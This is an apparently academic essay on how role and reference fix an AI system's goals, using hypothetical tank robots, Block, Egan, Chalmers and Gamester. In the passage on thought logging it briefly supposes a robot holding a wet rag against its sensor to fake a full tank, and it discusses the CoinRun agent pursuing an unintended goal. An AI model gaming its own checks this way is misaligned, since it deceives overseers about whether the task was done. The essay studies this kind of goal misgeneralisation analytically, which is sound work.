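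The claim that an AI system is trying to bring about human welfare constrains both factors. The system must have a state that functions as a goal and not just as a belief, and that goal must be about human welfare. How the system represents the outcome matters too. Oedipus tried to marry Jocasta, but it would be misleading to say that he tried to marry his mother, because he didn't know that she was his mother. The claim could be true of a system that does great harm, if its beliefs about what is good for people are wrong.

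The claim "It has the goal we specified" compares the system's goal with something outside the system. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likens desires to commands, and we can compare a goal with an order by asking whether the same states of the world would satisfy both. The goal and the order needn't have the same role. For example, the engineers' thoughts about water are connected with chemistry and water bills, while the robot's aren't. But "specified" is ambiguous, because the engineers may have written one thing into the scoring code and had another in mind. A robot that only wants its sensor to fire might have exactly the goal in the code.

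The claim "Its goal will survive an upgrade" is about how the two factors relate over time. An upgrade normally changes the system's role, since one that left it unchanged would achieve little. The claim therefore depends on whether the changed role is still paired with the old referent or, when the upgrade replaces the system's ontology, whether anything in the new model could be that referent.

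To apply these claims to the robots, suppose that each robot's goal concerns the liquid it trained with. Suppose also that the engineers in plant A ordered a tank full of water, and the engineers in plant B ordered a tank full of coolant. Later, the engineers in plant A train their robot further, still with water, so that it copes better with jammed valves. They then copy the new network into the robot in plant B.

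| Claim | What it constrains | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will open the valve when the sensor stops firing | Role | True | True |
| Before the upgrade, it was trying to fill the tank with water | Role and referent | True | False |
| Before the upgrade, it had the goal its engineers specified | Referent, compared with the specification | True | True |
| Its goal survived the upgrade | The relation between role and referent | True | False |

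The last row is the least obvious. The two networks matched before the upgrade and match after it. But the robot in plant B now uses a W from a network trained on water, so on a causal theory of reference its W stands for water, at least at first. This robot used to aim at coolant and now aims at water, even though it still fills its tank with coolant. Someone who meant only that the robot would keep doing its job would say that the goal had survived.

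### What role settles

In one of Block's examples, his trousers are on fire and he jumps into a swimming pool because he thinks water puts out fires. His duplicate on Twin Earth jumps into a pool of XYZ for the matching reason, and the same explanation covers both jumps.

*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) gives a more general reason to start with internal workings. A description of what a device computes is true of it in every environment, including those where we couldn't say what its states represent. This is useful for AI systems, which people often deploy in environments the designers never considered. If someone installs a tank robot where the pipes carry cooking oil, and the oil triggers the sensor, the engineers can predict what the robot will do with the valve without first deciding whether its W could refer to oil.

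Chalmers thinks that narrow content may be enough for many purposes of interpretability, which tries to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand. The main challenge he sets for the field is *thought logging*, in which a second system lists an AI system's goals and judgements as they occur. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and adopts the goal of making it. A similar log for a tank robot might show it planning to hold a wet rag against the sensor. The engineers in either plant could take the rag away without knowing what W refers to.

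A log also has to record attitudes because, as Chalmers points out, it matters greatly whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. This difference belongs to the attitude role, so two internally identical systems can't differ in it. That gives an engineer looking for dangerous plans a strong reason to examine role first.

Some philosophers argued that psychology may use only states that exact duplicates share. Stich reports that such arguments got a fair amount of attention, very little of it favourable, and that some critics denied that psychology is restricted in this way. The case for role requires only that role predicts what a system will choose, so it doesn't need the restriction.

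But role doesn't determine the outcome of the choice. Block says that narrow content is better for predicting decisions only "so long as information about the external world is ignored". We can use it to predict that his twin will jump, but not that the fire will go out, because that depends on whether XYZ puts out fires. Egan describes a device that works out depth from the difference between the images in two eyes. In a world where light travelled along bent paths, it would compute the same mathematical function, but the results would no longer be depths. Similarly, whether the robot "fills the tank with water" depends on the pipes as well as on the robot.

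However, role and plumbing together determine the outcome. If the robot opens the valve and the pipe carries coolant, the tank will hold coolant, whatever W refers to. So the fact that role alone doesn't determine outcomes is not yet an argument for reference. Such an argument would have to show that reference adds something to a description of the robot's workings and surroundings.

### What reference adds

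Designers care about what a system does to the world. Suppose the tank supplies the plant's sprinklers, so the engineers need it to hold water. What the robot is aiming at hardly matters while they test the liquid themselves, but it matters once they rely on the robot to deal with changes they haven't foreseen, such as a switch to coolant. A robot with the better model that learns of the switch will shut the valve only if it is aiming at water.

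Reference may also help to explain why an agent succeeds. According to *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism*, Field thought that explaining the successful behaviour of organisms requires a notion of truth reducible to physical terms. (He later came to treat "true" as a logical device.) Truth depends on reference, because the robot's belief that the valve lets in W is true only if the valve lets in what W refers to.

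Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, illustrates the idea with a game show in which the host puts a cheque for a million pounds in one of two boxes, and a contestant who picks the box with the cheque keeps the money. Alison sees the cheque go into box X, picks box X and wins. Bryan sees the same thing, but then somebody secretly moves the cheque to box Y. He picks box X and gets nothing. Alison and Bryan have the same relevant beliefs and the same desire, so one psychological explanation covers both choices. It seems natural to say that only Alison succeeded because only her belief about the cheque was true.

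Gamester calls an action *psychologically pertinent* to an outcome if the agent believes it will bring the outcome about, and *effectively pertinent* if it really will. Role tells us which actions an agent takes to serve its goal, and facts about the world tell us what those actions will cause. An agent succeeds when an action it takes in order to bring about a certain outcome does bring about *that* outcome. To apply this to a robot, we need to know which outcome its goal is about, so we need the second factor as well. (Gamester is writing about truth and doesn't draw this conclusion about goals.)

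*Deflationists* about truth share Field's later view and think that the word "true" adds nothing to the explanation here. Gamester discusses an example from the deflationist Paul Horwich, in which Bill wants a beer and believes that nodding will get him one. His desire and belief explain why he nods. Another fact, perhaps that the bartender knows his habits, explains why nodding gets him a beer. Together, these facts explain Bill's success without the claim that his belief is true.

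Against this, Gamester introduces a third contestant, Callum. Somebody moves his cheque to box Y as well, and he also picks box X. But a billionaire in the audience loves box X and is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds. Callum did what he thought would make him a millionaire, and it did, so the deflationist's style of explanation fits him as well as it fits Alison. Yet only Callum's success was a coincidence, so Gamester concludes that the deflationist has left something out.

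Something similar could happen in plant A. Suppose someone has switched the pipe to coolant without telling the robot. The robot opens the valve, and the noise brings a night watchman, who notices the coolant, drains the tank and fills it with water from a hose. If the robot's goal is a tank full of water, it has succeeded. An engineer who only counts successes will include this one, but she shouldn't expect another when the watchman is away. Even if Gamester is wrong about deflationism, she has a reason to ask whether the robot succeeded because its beliefs were true. A deflationist could ask the same thing by listing facts about the pipe and the watchman, but would still have to know what the robot's beliefs are about to choose which facts to list.

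*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* argues that the causal connections that fix reference don't stand in any of the commonly cited explanatory relations to successful action. The training that connected W with water happened long ago, and the tank fills tonight because the valve is open and the pipe is full of water. This seems right about a single success, but the robot's training helps to explain why it has kept opening the valve at the right times over a year. On some theories, the same training gave W its referent. The training then explains both this steady record and the reference, but it doesn't follow that the reference explains the record. So it is probably best to say that the referent of W determines which facts about the pipes count toward the robot's success, without being a further cause of it.

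Reference can also help with prediction. Block's Fred avoids open spaces however he thinks of them. Similarly, a language model might refuse to release coolant into the drain under every name and picture the engineers have tried. If the model responds to the liquid however it represents it, they can predict that it will refuse a new request without finding out which internal representation the request will activate. Block limits this kind of prediction to cases with lawlike connections between the world and what people think and do. For a language model, the connection has to hold across names it hasn't encountered yet, and the experiments on models that know a fact under one name but not another are a reason to test new names before relying on the prediction.

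### Whether reference does any causal work

If W referred to coolant instead of water, every number in the robot's network could still be the same. Reference may therefore seem unable to explain anything the robot does.

Egan accepts that what a state represents doesn't affect the computation, but she denies that this makes content useless. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision. In our environment, certain states in the theory vary with the depth and orientation of surfaces. The same device would compute the same mathematical function in all environments, but it would enable an animal to see only in some of them. A theory of vision has to explain how the animal detects depth, so it has to mention depth, even though depth isn't a property of anything in the animal's head.

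Keys are similar. A key turns a lock because of its shape, and nothing inside it depends on which door it was cut for. An exact duplicate in another town might open a garden shed. But to explain why a tenant got into her own flat and not the one next door, we have to say which lock her key fits. In the same way, the robot's internal workings explain why it opens the valve, but to explain why it achieved its goal, we have to mention the liquid.

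However, part of Egan's account doesn't carry over to goals. The states of a visual system might happen to match movements in the stock market, and we could then interpret the system as tracking share prices. Egan says we can ignore this interpretation because the theory is meant to explain vision and the system has no causal connection with the market. With goals, an interpretation that nobody intended may be the correct one. The designers of the CoinRun agent were interested in coins, but during training both the coin and the right-hand end of the level were causally connected with what the agent did. If the designers' interests settled the interpretation, the agent would count as having wanted the coin, even though it later ran past it. We need evidence from the agent to choose between interpretations of its goal, because otherwise we will tend to find the goal we hoped to give it.

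### Doing without both factors

In their book on AI, Cappelen and Dever invent a "dismissive sceptic" called Alfred, who appears in a chapter titled "Philosophers, Go Away!". A similar sceptic about alignment claims could argue that neither factor is necessary. If engineers could specify what a system would do in every relevant environment, and what would result, they could check the results for anything bad without deciding what the system's states mean.

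This works well for a thermostat. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. But its owner only needs to know the rule for when the heating comes on.

For a more complicated system, the specification would be enormous. A sensor that is either on or off, read once a minute, can produce 2⁶⁰ different sequences in an hour, which is more than a billion billion. The engineers can run the network on any of these sequences without listing them all, but they can't run it on every one. Chalmers also mentions the halting problem: no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For the same reason, there may be no general method for answering questions such as whether a system will *ever* pick up a rag. If the system keeps learning, the engineers would also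 have to specify how each environment changes it.

A sceptic would also need to decide which environments are relevant enough to list. An engineer who has never thought of coolant won't list a plant with coolant in its pipes. In practice, people choose informative tests by guessing what goal a system might have, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. A sceptic who draws up the list this way has used hypotheses about goals, even if the finished list doesn't mention them.

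Even a complete specification would leave things out. Replying to the objection that we can predict AI systems without attributing beliefs and goals to them, Chalmers says that a purely algorithmic explanation may be too hard for people to understand, doesn't tell us *why* the system acted, and may miss generalisations. Lucie, the loan applicant in Cappelen and Dever's example, faces the first two problems. The bank lets her watch the whole calculation, from about 100,000 numbers describing her to the score of 550, but she still can't tell whether the trouble was her income, late credit card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. To illustrate the third problem, suppose a robot frees a jammed valve on Monday and carries water in a bucket on Tuesday. A list of its behaviour would contain two unrelated facts, but someone who realises that the robot is trying to fill a tank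 might predict that it will phone the water company on Wednesday.

Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better than explanations in terms of goals. The sceptic can therefore keep any claim about what a system will do. Claims about what it is trying to do are harder to replace, because the two tank robots could behave identically in every environment and still be trying to do different things. The sceptic can reply that engineers can ignore a difference that never affects behaviour, which would be reasonable if they had the complete specification. Nobody has one for a large AI system, so engineers have to extrapolate from a limited number of tests, and what they should expect in a new environment depends on what they think the system is pursuing.

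### Three thousand tests in one plant

People can easily mistake evidence about role for evidence about reference. Suppose the engineers in plant A run 3,000 tests on the robot with the better model. They jam the valve, open a leak, or drain the tank at night, and the robot fills the tank every time. If the tests are independent and typical of what the robot will face, the engineers can be about 95% confident that it will fail less than once in a thousand times. (A robot that failed exactly that often would have only a 5% chance of passing every test.) This is good evidence about what the robot will do in plant A.

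The engineers then report that the robot has the goal they specified, a tank full of water. But in all 3,000 tests the pipe carried ordinary water, which triggers the sensor, so a robot that wanted a tank full of whatever triggers the sensor would also have passed. Since the results are equally probable on either hypothesis, an engineer who started with even odds between the two goals should still have even odds after the tests.

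They would learn more from one of the choices in the last section, where the robot believes that the pipe carries coolant that triggers the sensor. Suppose the robot acts on its goal 95% of the time, whichever goal it has, and the odds that it wants water start out even. If it leaves the valve shut, those odds rise to 19 to 1, because a robot that wants water does this 95% of the time and the other kind only 5%. If it does the same in a second, independent test, the odds rise to 361 to 1.

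The engineers could also make the opposite mistake. They might see in the training records that every point the robot earned depended on a laboratory test for water, and conclude that it will turn down coolant. The records are evidence about what W refers to, at least on some theories. But they don't show that the robot learned to act on the difference between water and coolant, and the engineers have to offer it coolant to find out.
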